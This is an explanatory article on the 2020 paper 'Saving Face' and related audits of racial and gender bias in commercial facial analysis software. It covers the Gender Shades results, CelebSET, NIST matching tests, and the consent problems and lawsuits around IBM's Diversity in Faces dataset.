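# "Saving Face" (2020): facial recognition auditors on the limits and harms of their own audits

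## The paper and the audits that led to it

*Saving Face* (2020) is a research paper about the ethics of testing facial recognition software for bias. Its authors are Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Joy Buolamwini, Joonseok Lee and Emily Denton, who presented it at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in New York in February 2020. Three of them had already run well-known tests of this kind. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured how often commercial software got a person's gender wrong, and found that it made this mistake far more often with darker-skinned women than with any other group. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) checked whether the companies had fixed the problem. In *Saving Face*, the auditors examine their own method, including what such tests miss and whom they can hurt.

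### What the software does and how outsiders test it

People use "facial recognition" loosely for several kinds of software. "Saving Face" calls them all facial processing technology and divides them by task. Face detection finds the faces in an image. Facial analysis infers something about a person from the face, such as age or gender. Identification matches a face to a particular person, either by comparing it with one stored photograph (as when a phone unlocks) or by searching a gallery (as when police look for a suspect among mugshots). The audits of 2018 and 2019 tested only one form of facial analysis, though much of the public worry was about identification, a mismatch that Amazon later emphasized.

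Companies such as Microsoft and IBM sold these functions to other developers through an API, an interface that accepts an image and returns a prediction. An app maker could add gender classification to a product without building the classifier, but would pass on any faults in it to the app's users.

An outside auditor can use the same interface. The auditor assembles a benchmark, which is a fixed set of photographs labeled with the right answers. The auditor then sends each photograph through the API and compares the predictions with the labels. The error rate for a group is the share of its processed faces that the software got wrong. Researchers call this a black-box audit because the auditor never sees the code or the training data. It needs no cooperation from the company and tests the product that customers buy, but it gives no direct evidence of why a system fails.

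### Gender Shades

Buolamwini came to the subject by accident as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, while building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the installation's commercial face tracker worked so unreliably on darker skin that a lighter-skinned teammate had to demonstrate it. She then submitted photos of herself to other programs. Several found no face in some of the photos, and when they did find one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

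Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark because the two existing ones they examined, IJB-A and Adience, consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%). Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so software could fail on nearly all of them and still score well. The new Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) holds official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries were chosen because African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the range of skin tones, and because their parliaments ranked high for their share of women. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of sunburn and skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Dividing the faces by skin type and gender gave four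 intersectional subgroups, and the smallest, darker-skinned women, made up 21.3% of the set.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They tested only binary gender classification, in which the software labels each face male or female. They used the products' two labels but noted that these labels leave out transgender identities. The error rates, in percent, were as follows:

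| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A coin toss would get half of these faces right, so an error rate of 34.7% is very bad. Two of the systems did only slightly better than chance on women with the darkest skin type, with error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%. The last column helps to explain how such a fault could go unnoticed, since Microsoft could truthfully have advertised almost 94% accuracy on this benchmark. Darker-skinned women accounted for at least 61% of each system's mistakes.

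The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the difference in error rates. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were comparable to the European ones in resolution and included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Error rates still ran from 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and reached at most 1.6% for lighter-skinned men, so image quality is unlikely to be the main cause. The two researchers acknowledged that skin colour itself may not be the cause either, because face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data could produce the same result. They expected higher error rates on ordinary snapshots, since the portraits were posed and mostly well lit.

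### Actionable Auditing

The auditors released these results much as security researchers disclose a software flaw, by warning the vendor privately, allowing time for a repair, and then telling the public, even if the vendor hasn't fixed it. They first documented the fault in the test results of May 2017. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and told them when it would become public. On 9 February 2018 the results appeared with the names included, and *The New York Times* covered them the same day. Finally, Buolamwini reported the responses the companies had sent in the meantime, and presented IBM's figures for an updated product alongside her own. The auditors deliberately named several rivals at once, because if one company repairs its product, the others look bad until they do the same.

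Raji, then an engineering student at the University of Toronto, ran the follow-up as a Media Lab intern in the summer of 2018, according to U of T Engineering. On 21 August 2018 the auditors tested the current versions of the three products on the same benchmark, which they had not shared with any company between the two audits. They also added two companies that the first audit had not named: Amazon, which was promoting its Rekognition service to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Raji and Buolamwini released the results on 24 January 2019. The table gives the accuracy gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the subgroups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

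| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | No | no test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | no test | 31.37 |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM about two months after the December warning and the other two about six months after it. Error fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. It hardly changed for lighter-skinned men, for whom it was already near zero. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had narrowed the gaps without lowering overall accuracy. Amazon was "where their competitors were a year ago", Buolamwini said in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019).

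People understandably took this as proof that public naming works. The companies the auditors had named improved within months, while those they had not named had results much like the named companies' earlier ones. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in AI image generators, still cites the retest as showing that public evaluations can bring about meaningful change.

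The evidence that the audit caused the improvements is weaker than the table makes it look. The auditors had not tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may have been improving just as fast from a worse start, and Raji and Buolamwini drew no conclusion about their rate of progress. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, and that it was not "specifically a response to her paper". By his account, the work began around the middle of 2017, roughly half a year before the auditors wrote to IBM. The audit can hardly have started the rebuild, though it may well have sped it up, and it did give IBM a new benchmark, which Puri said his team had taken up directly.

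How much IBM improved also depends on how the results are scored. On its own reconstruction of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM counted only predictions above a 99% confidence threshold, while the auditors used whichever label scored higher. A developer who never sets such a threshold gets an error rate closer to the auditors' figure. But the auditors' scoring excludes every face that the software fails to detect, so it would not penalize a system for the fault that first caught Buolamwini's attention.

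Amazon rejected the findings. Matt Wood, who ran its cloud division's AI work, told VentureBeat that facial analysis and facial recognition are different features built on different technology, so one can't be judged by testing the other. He added that his team had tested an up-to-date version of Rekognition at the 99% threshold and found no false matches. That test was of matching faces to identities, so it has no bearing on gender errors. More relevantly, Amazon also said that its internal tests of an updated version had found no difference in gender classification across ethnicities. Amazon had made a significant update in November 2018, after the retest, so both sets of results could be correct for the versions tested. In April 2019 a group of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit. Insurance Journal reported their argument that bias in one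 kind of system is "cause for concern" in the other. That phrase seems about right, because the error rate for police searches can't be worked out from an error rate for gender classification.

### From exposing bias to vouching for products

In May 2019, Buolamwini presented both studies to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). She also told the committee that evaluating face software, like building it, depends on collecting images of faces in bulk, often without people's knowledge, and that labelling those faces by race or gender can take away people's say in how others describe them. The auditors therefore already had some of the doubts in *Saving Face* when they presented their results to Congress.

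The way others were using audits prompted the new paper. Bills and policy memos had begun to treat such tests as something close to a certificate of safety. The U.S. Senate's *Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act of 2019*, a bill from Roy Blunt and Brian Schatz, would have required companies that offer facial recognition online to open an API to at least one independent tester, who could check the product for accuracy and bias. In a summary of the bill, its sponsors presented this testing, together with human review of harmful decisions, as their answer to concerns about both. The bill doesn't declare a tested product safe, but it sets no minimum score and no penalty for a poor one, so a company could advertise simply that its product had been tested.

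Raji and colleagues accept that audits are essential for exposing biased products. Their thesis is that a well-meant audit can still harm the people whom the auditor wants to protect, and that auditors must design their work so as not to add to the damage that the audited system does. They illustrate this with a further audit of their own, built on a set of celebrity photographs called CelebSET. They raise five concerns, two about the design of an audit and three about aims that pull against each other:

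1. Scope of impact: when an auditor picks certain groups, tasks and companies, the repairs tend to go there, and faults elsewhere can stay as they are.
2. Procedural fairness: accuracy scores reveal little about how a company designed, built and documented its system, so an auditor has to look at that as well.
3. Privacy against representation: to include marginalised people in a benchmark, someone has to collect and store their faces, possibly without their consent.
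4. Intersectionality against group-based measurement: an auditor can compare error rates only after sorting people into a few fixed groups, which many people's identities do not fit.
5. Transparency against overexposure: the more an auditor discloses about a benchmark, the more easily others can check the work, and the more easily companies can tune their products to pass it.

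## Testing commercial systems: what CelebSET and later audits found

By 2019 companies were selling many face-processing functions besides gender classification, but no benchmark let outsiders test the whole range on groups defined by both skin type and gender. Raji and colleagues built CelebSET to make such tests possible. They started from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and chose 20 of the most photographed people from each of four groups: darker men, darker women, lighter men and lighter women. They picked ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person, for a total of 1,600 images, or 400 per group.

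CelebSET's labels are rougher than those of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, for which a dermatologist had rated every face. Raji and colleagues took ethnicity tags from two celebrity fan sites and judged skin type by eye, using celebrities with a reported Fitzpatrick type as a guide. "Darker" means someone tagged Black with skin of type III to VI, and "lighter" means someone tagged White with skin of type I to III. Two people with type III skin can therefore be in different groups.

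In October 2019 they ran the images through the APIs of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. They scored five tasks: gender, age, the celebrity's name, whether the person was smiling, and face detection. An age estimate counted as correct if it fell within "an 8-year acceptance margin". For detection, they checked whether the software's box around a face overlapped enough with the labelled one. The table gives the accuracy gap on each task in percentage points.

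| Company | Gender | Age | Name | Smile | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 | 4.25 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

### Do companies fix only what auditors test?

The gender results resemble those of the 2018 retest. Microsoft and Amazon, whose gender classifiers the auditors had already publicly criticised, had almost no gap left, while Clarifai had a large one. But on age, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of nearly 30 points, with the lowest accuracy for darker women. Raji and colleagues write that this "may imply" that outside audits push companies to fix only the tasks on which someone has publicly tested them. This would be overfitting to an audit, which means improving on what the auditor tested without improving as much elsewhere.

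The idea is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. Clarifai is only one company, and it may differ from the other two in many ways besides never having been audited. Nobody had measured the age gaps on these images before 2019, so they may have been shrinking too. Age is also harder to classify than gender. Microsoft got 99.94% of genders right but only 74.09% of ages, and a system that is almost always right can't have a large gap.

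The remaining columns don't fit the idea well. *Gender Shades* and its follow-up had not tested name recognition or detection either, yet Microsoft's and Amazon's gaps on those tasks were fairly small. All three companies' smile detectors did worst on lighter men, which isn't what one would expect if companies had simply neglected darker-skinned women on every unaudited task. A small gap can also hide poor performance. Clarifai's smile detector was right 56.19% of the time on a set in which half the faces smile, so its results were similar across the four groups mainly because it did little better than chance on all of them. The table does support the more modest claim that a company can repair one function and still sell another that works much worse for darker-skinned women.

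The results are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. With 400 images in a group, one image changes the group's score by 0.25 points. Microsoft's whole gender gap therefore comes from one photograph of a darker woman, and Amazon's from two photographs, so these gaps are too small to rank the companies by. The age gaps amount to well over a hundred images each, but each group contains only 20 people, with 20 pictures of each. If software misjudges a particular face, it will probably misjudge many of the pictures of it, and each person accounts for five points of the group's score. A 29-point gap is equivalent to getting about six more people entirely wrong. That is too large to dismiss, though a different choice of celebrities could easily move it by several points.

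A company can also overfit to a benchmark's images. The auditors had published enough detail about the parliamentary benchmark for anyone to rebuild it, as IBM did, and they later acknowledged that some products might have become good at those portraits in particular. CelebSET offers a partial check because its faces belong to different people. Microsoft made one gender error on it and Amazon made four, so their improvement evidently extended beyond parliamentarians. But celebrities' pictures are all over the internet, and a company could have trained on them. Raji and colleagues expect CelebSET to go out of date because any company can train on IMDB-WIKI.

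### What four groups can hide

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term "intersectionality" in 1989. It refers to how systems of power interlock, so that someone who belongs to several marginalised groups faces a different kind of disadvantage, not just the sum of the separate ones. An audit with four subgroups draws on this idea but, as Raji and colleagues admit, captures little of it. A group's error rate doesn't measure what an error does to the person affected.

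CelebSET has no category for Asian or Hispanic people, and its only genders are male and female. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because a face check had locked them out of their accounts, a fault that testing on CelebSET could not have revealed.

The groups also differ in age, which nobody intended. The lighter women in CelebSET are 32 years old on average, the darker women 37, the lighter men 39 and the darker men 41. If software does better on younger faces, lighter women will score well for reasons unrelated to skin or gender. Raji and colleagues conclude that age may explain some of the disparities. It can't easily explain the gap in Amazon's age estimates, though, because Amazon did best on lighter men, who were slightly older on average than the darker women, on whom it did worst. Microsoft did best on lighter women, the youngest group,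 so age is a more serious concern in its results.

This imbalance also allows what computer scientists call fairness gerrymandering, in which a system looks fair across the groups tested but remains unfair to others. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 400 images of darker men, 300 of them older and 100 younger. The software gets 285 of the older faces and 60 of the younger ones right, for a group score of 86.25%. If the company then fixes every error on the older men and none on the younger, the score rises to 90%. The measured gap with other groups narrows, but the software still gets 40 of the 100 younger faces wrong.

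An auditor could add age as a third attribute, but three age bands would split CelebSET's 80 people into 12 groups of about seven, and each person would account for about 14 percentage points of a group's score. With finer groups, an auditor can find more hidden gaps but measures each one less reliably. The only way to avoid this tradeoff is to collect more faces.

### Skin tone or hair length?

Age is one confounder, something that varies with the attribute under study and may be the real cause of a difference. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) identifies hair length as another in the parliamentary portraits, where almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that tended to label people with short hair as men would therefore make most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women, even if skin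 tone had no effect on its results.

To separate the two, the researchers used a neural network that generates realistic faces. People first rated 5,000 generated faces for skin tone, hair length, apparent gender and other features. The researchers used these ratings to work out how to adjust the generator so that one feature changed while the rest stayed roughly the same. They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Because the generator sometimes changed more than the intended feature, people rated these faces too, and the researchers used those ratings as the correct labels. Discarding unconvincing or ambiguous faces and those of children left 5,335 images for testing two gender classifiers the researchers had trained themselves.

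On a rebuilt version of the parliamentary benchmark, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women, just as the commercial products had in 2017. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect. The classifiers made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones. Age, make-up and facial hair also affected their accuracy.

The unequal error rates in *Gender Shades* still stand after this study, but they are poor evidence that skin colour itself causes the errors. Balakrishnan and three colleagues all had ties to Amazon Web Services, the division that sells Rekognition, and they tested their own classifiers instead of anyone's product. Their face generator was trained on photos of mostly white faces, and they noticed afterwards that earrings, which they had not measured, might also matter. They were also asking what causes the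 errors, while *Gender Shades* measured whom the errors affect. Knowing the cause helps an engineer decide whether to collect more dark-skinned faces or more short-haired women, but a darker-skinned woman misclassified as a man is no better off for learning that her hair was the reason. The researchers accept that ordinary benchmarks give useful information about unequal effects on the people tested.

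Racial differences do not always disappear when other features are controlled for. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) applied a similar method to software that matches faces to identities. People judged how much two generated faces looked like the same person. All three research models they tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces.

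### Running CelebSET again

Two years after the original audit, *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) used the CelebSET images to test Microsoft and Amazon again, and replaced Clarifai with Face++. The study focused on how the products handled distorted images, but it tested the unaltered ones first. The table combines its results with those from 2019, giving accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

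| Measure | Amazon, 2019 | Amazon, rerun | Microsoft, 2019 | Microsoft, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | 99.75 | 99.50 | 99.94 | 99.31 |
| Smile accuracy | 94.16 | 88.62 | 79.94 | 92.88 |
| Age accuracy | 58.40 | 40.94 | 74.09 | 52.87 |
| Age gap | 29.10 | 19.25 | 29.47 | 16.00 |

Jaiswal and colleagues call the fall in age accuracy alarming and suggest that fixing one function may have damaged another. That would be an example of an audit causing harm, but the two teams may have scored age differently. Jaiswal and colleagues accepted estimates within four years of the true age in either direction, an eight-year window. "Saving Face" uses an "8-year margin", which could mean the same window or eight years in either direction. If it means the latter, an estimate six years off would have counted as right in 2019 and wrong in the rerun, even if the software had not changed.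 The comparison is harder still for Amazon's product, which returns a range of ages 10 to 18 years wide. Jaiswal and colleagues used the midpoint, while Raji and colleagues say only that they chose their margin to accommodate the range.

The two competing products' age scores each fell by roughly 20 points while their gender scores barely moved, which is about what a stricter margin would produce. The products may also have got worse, but we can't tell from these figures. Jaiswal and colleagues state in their abstract that bias has increased for age prediction, but in their own figures the gap shrank at both companies. If the margin changed, neither conclusion is safe. Whether or not it changed, darker-skinned women got the least accurate age estimates from both companies in both audits.

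A less visible choice is how to score faces that the software never finds. The 2018 auditors left them out of the calculation, while Jaiswal and colleagues appear to have counted them as errors, and the difference can be large. Jaiswal's team also tested 7,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection that covers seven ethnic groups, and reported that Microsoft got the gender right in 80% of them. But Microsoft's software had found a face in only 5,717 of the pictures, or 82%, so it must have been right about 98% of the time when it found one. Most of the apparent errors in gender classification are therefore failures of detection, and the same may be true of much of the 20.2-point gap between Latina women and Black men.

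Both methods are reasonable. Counting an undetected face as an error reflects that the software has still failed the customer, while separating out detection failures shows engineers which component to fix. Even Microsoft's slight drop on CelebSET, 0.63 points, equals ten images, the same number in which its software found no face.

IBM got a far lower error rate than the auditors by using a confidence cutoff, which excludes the faces the system is less sure about. If those faces are mostly of darker-skinned women, the cutoff also removes the evidence of the accuracy gap. An error rate calculated this way means little unless the tester also publishes how many faces from each group fell below the cutoff.

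Picture quality can matter more than any of these choices. When Jaiswal and colleagues added coarse colour noise to the 1,600 CelebSET images, Microsoft's software found a face in only 683, and its gender gap rose from 1 point on the clean images to 36.25 points. It performed worst on Black men and women. Amazon's software found only 20 faces.

### Matching faces to identities

Police search for suspects with software that compares a stranger's face with a gallery of photographs. CelebSET's name task was similar, but it covered only celebrities whom the companies' products were already built to recognize. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested matching on ordinary people's faces. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people.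 They pointed out that critics had cited the gender audits as proof that face recognition was inaccurate, though those audits had not tested face recognition.

Matching software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a fixed threshold. A false negative occurs when the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, who may have to try again to unlock a phone. A false positive occurs when it matches pictures of two different people, which in a police search may put the wrong person under suspicion. Grother and colleagues found that false negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common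 for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than for men.

The pattern had exceptions. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter a great deal. A few very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives. The study confirmed that the auditors' broad suspicion also applied to matching, though not to every product. NIST relies on developers to submit their algorithms, some of them prototypes, so its results may not describe the version that a police force buys.

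Large differences have persisted in some software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes an example in which searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women about 19 times as often. Part of this comes from the make-up of the gallery, because a group with more people in it has more chances of a false match. But the gallery held only about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so most of the difference must come from the software. In another example, the rate was never more than three times that of Eastern European women. CelebSET has no Asian faces, so a buyer could not tell these two cases apart even from a perfect score on it.

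*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that demographic gaps remained in NIST's latest one-to-one matching tests, even as different companies took the lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) concludes that large gains in accuracy have not eliminated differences between groups. The best systems now make about one error in a thousand attempts under good conditions with a cooperative subject. The report warns that the differences may be larger in surveillance pictures, where they are also harder to measure.

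Age estimation, the task with CelebSET's largest gaps, has improved more. In 2024 NIST published its first test of age estimation software in ten years, which found that the average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years. Errors were still almost always larger for women. By May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, both the average error and the differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms. This fits the suspicion that companies improve on tasks that are publicly tested, but growing demand for online age checks could explain it equally well.

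Singal (2026) explains in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of products changes with the ages and groups tested, the resolution of the images and the age threshold the buyer wants to enforce. A buyer therefore still can't simply choose the top-ranked product.

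## Inspecting how datasets and products were made: consent and hidden choices

Suppose two companies sell face software that scores equally well on every group. One paid volunteers for their photographs, and the other copied pictures from the internet without telling anyone. A black-box audit would give both products the same result. Raji and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge procedural fairness too, by asking how each company collected its data, which tests it ran, what documentation it published and what safeguards it adopted.

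Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for methods of tracing how a system reaches a prediction. In face analysis, that might mean identifying which parts of an image influence the result and making sure they don't stand in for race. Raji and colleagues think this is too limited, because a company can harm people before its software makes any predictions, for example by taking their photographs to build it.

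### The comparison with tax audits

Raji and colleagues support their argument with an analogy to tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors examined companies' internal practices and record-keeping instead of looking only at the financial documents the companies submitted. They write that the companies then paid more of their taxes and felt less intimidated by the auditors. A firm can tidy up its accounts for an inspection more easily than it can fake the whole process behind them. Similarly, a software company could tune a product to a benchmark without changing how it collects data.

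The two tax studies they cite, however, examined how taxpayers' views of fairness relate to compliance, not audits of companies. Murphy (2004), in *Procedural justice and tax compliance*, interviewed 29 people around the Australian mining town of Kalgoorlie who had invested in schemes to reduce their tax. The tax office had disallowed deductions up to six years old and demanded back taxes, interest and penalties from about 42,000 such investors. Many interviewees had resisted because they thought the office had treated them unfairly. Faizal, Palil and colleagues (2017), in *Perception on justice, trust and tax compliance behavior in Malaysia*, analysed questionnaires from 90 academics and found that those who thought the tax authority's procedures were fair also tended to report complying more.

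In this research, "procedural justice" means how fairly an authority treats the people it deals with. For auditors of face software, the lesson would be about their own conduct, since a company may cooperate more readily if they warn it and let it respond before they publish, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. That is useful advice, but it isn't evidence that inspecting a company's process works better than testing its product. The better argument for inspection is that nobody can learn from an accuracy score whether people agreed to the use of their photographs.

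### Which celebrities can the products name?

To show what an inspection can add, Raji and colleagues looked at the lists of celebrities that the products could name. A celebrity recognizer can only return a name from its list, so a test that uses listed celebrities can't reveal who is missing. Clarifai let customers see all 10,000 of its names through the API. The researchers estimated Microsoft's list from a dataset of 100,000 celebrity identities that the company had released. Amazon disclosed no list. The researchers then looked up the names on the two fan sites they had used for CelebSET's ethnicity tags.

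| Ethnicity label | Clarifai | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4,861 (74.5%) | 15,536 (37.3%) |
| Black | 534 (8.2%) | 8,816 (21.1%) |
| Asian | 172 (2.6%) | 7,838 (18.8%) |
| Indian | 125 (1.9%) | 1,316 (3.2%) |
| Middle Eastern | 31 (0.5%) | 995 (2.4%) |
| Hispanic | 0 | 10 (0.02%) |
| Other or mixed | 800 (12.3%) | 7,167 (17.2%) |
| All labelled names | 6,523 | 41,678 |

Raji and colleagues conclude that Microsoft "appears to have a more inclusive design". That is probably right, but they found labels for only 65% of Clarifai's names and about 42% of Microsoft's. Depending on how many of the unlabelled names belong to white people, Microsoft's list could be anywhere from 16% to 74% white, and Clarifai's from 49% to 83%. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, but the ranges overlap, so the counts alone don't prove that Clarifai's list is whiter. The labels are also doubtful, because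 it is hard to believe that only ten of more than 41,000 celebrities are Hispanic. The fan sites may have put most Hispanic people under other headings.

It's also unclear what the right proportions would be. A company could match the world's population, its own customers or the people its customers look up, and each choice would produce a different list. Not everyone benefits from being on a list, because software that can name a person can also pick that person out of a stranger's photograph. A longer list therefore reduces the privacy of more people.

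Clarifai disclosed the most of the three companies and looked worst in the inspection, while Amazon disclosed nothing and avoided embarrassing figures. If auditors can inspect only what companies choose to reveal, companies have a reason to reveal less. Raji and colleagues admit that nobody had yet developed a full method for auditing a product's development. In the meantime, they suggest that audits require standard documents such as datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected and what it is suitable for, and model cards, which give similar information about a trained model. Gebru, Mitchell and Raji had helped to devise these formats. Such documents would make omissions easier to spot, but companies write their own, so outsiders still need a way to check them.

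### How balancing a benchmark exposes some people more

Raji and colleagues also scrutinize the data choices behind their own benchmark, CelebSET, which they took from IMDB-WIKI. Of the 414,344 images in IMDB-WIKI that they counted by ethnicity, 81.8% showed white people and 7.2% showed Black people. The collection also had fewer pictures of each person from the less common groups. An auditor building a balanced benchmark from such a collection has to take a much larger share of the pictures of Black people than of white people.

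The effect is easy to calculate. CelebSET has 800 images of darker-skinned people, all tagged Black, and 800 of lighter-skinned people, all tagged white. IMDB-WIKI had 29,613 images with the first tag and 338,896 with the second. The share of each pool that ended up in the benchmark was therefore:

- Black: 800 / 29,613 = 2.70%
- White: 800 / 338,896 = 0.24%

An image of a Black person was thus, on average, about 11 times as likely to be in CelebSET as an image of a white person. Raji and colleagues say only "twice the likelihood", which considerably understates their point, going by the counts they publish. They don't explain that figure and may have calculated it from a different pool, such as the celebrities with enough smiling and unsmiling pictures to qualify.

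The size of the benchmark doesn't affect this ratio if an auditor takes the same number of images from each group, because that number cancels out and leaves only the sizes of the two pools. A smaller benchmark would expose fewer people from both groups, but its error rates would be less reliable. Adding more pictures of Black people to the source collection would lower the ratio, but it would also mean collecting more Black people's faces.

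The ratio describes an average image, not any one person's risk. Raji and colleagues picked the most photographed people in each group, so the extra exposure fell on 40 Black celebrities whose pictures were already easy to find. The same ratio is more troubling when the pictures show private individuals.

### Why CelebSET had no consent

Raji and colleagues say that public figures have, in a legal sense, accepted that others may use their likeness freely, but acknowledge that this is not the same as agreeing to be in a test set for face software. Ideally, each person would opt in after learning what the dataset was for, but the researchers write that the celebrities were "effectively unreachable".

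CelebSET contains only 80 people, most of whom presumably have agents, and the paper mentions no attempt to ask any of them for consent. Many would have ignored the request, and a benchmark of those who agreed might have been less balanced. The researchers could instead have recruited volunteers who weren't celebrities. That would have taken more time and money, and they would have needed another way to test whether the products could name famous people.

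The alternative is to include people by default and let them opt out. Raji and colleagues reject this as largely meaningless, because someone who never learns of a dataset can't ask to be removed from it. Removing people also changes the benchmark, so successive audits wouldn't measure quite the same thing.

The researchers made all of CelebSET's images available with the paper, which helps others check the results but also spreads the faces further. They write that the dataset lacks children because of legal restrictions on exposing them online, but by their own figures the youngest person in it is 14.

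### Diversity in Faces

IBM provided the best-known example of a company collecting faces in the name of fairness. In June 2018, four months after *Gender Shades* came out, Mojsilovic and Smith (2018) blamed much of the bias in face analysis systems on a lack of diverse training data. *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset* announced that the company would release more than a million labelled images from the photo-sharing site Flickr for training these systems. It also promised a separate test set of 36,000 faces, spread equally across ethnicities, genders and ages.

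The large dataset, Diversity in Faces, appeared in January 2019. In the paper of the same name, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) cited *Gender Shades* as evidence of the problem and reported that more than 80% of the faces were lighter-skinned in six of the eight earlier collections they compared. They used software to find suitable faces in a public collection of about 100 million Flickr photos, discarding those that were small or turned too far from the camera. For each of the remaining 970,000 or so faces, they recorded ten kinds of measurement, including distances between facial features, symmetry, skin colour, and estimated age and gender.

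The dataset was less diverse than its name suggested. Merler and colleagues acknowledge that it is not "completely balanced" because Flickr's users are not a balanced group. They wanted to give researchers a way to measure how varied a set of faces is, which they thought had to come before anyone could build a balanced one. IBM's 2018 announcement had also promised labels for people's identities, but the released dataset had none, and its terms of use prohibited trying to identify anyone.

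IBM chose photos with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture without paying for it. But the photographer grants the licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reported, following an investigation by NBC News, that IBM had express consent from neither the photographers nor the people pictured. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, found that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in a sample of the photos. Harvey adds that many of the licences required IBM to credit the photographer, and that IBM did not do so.

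In Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), IBM defended the project as research intended to make face recognition more accurate, with no commercial purpose, and said that anyone could opt out. The opt-out worked badly in practice, as Raji and colleagues would have predicted. IBM offered no way to find out whether a picture was in the dataset, according to CBS News, so people had to use a search tool built by NBC and then email the company. Robitzki's *Finders Keepers* relays NBC's report that one photographer had more than 1,000 pictures in the dataset and that IBM deleted only four.

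### The lawsuits

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is unusually strict. It requires a company to get written consent before collecting a person's biometric identifiers, which include scans of "face geometry". In 2020 two Illinois residents whose photos were in the dataset, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and four companies that they said had obtained the dataset from it. They sought $1,000 from IBM for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or deliberate one, on behalf of everyone in the same position. The dataset contained close to a million faces, so the total could have been very large even if only a small fraction came from Illinois.

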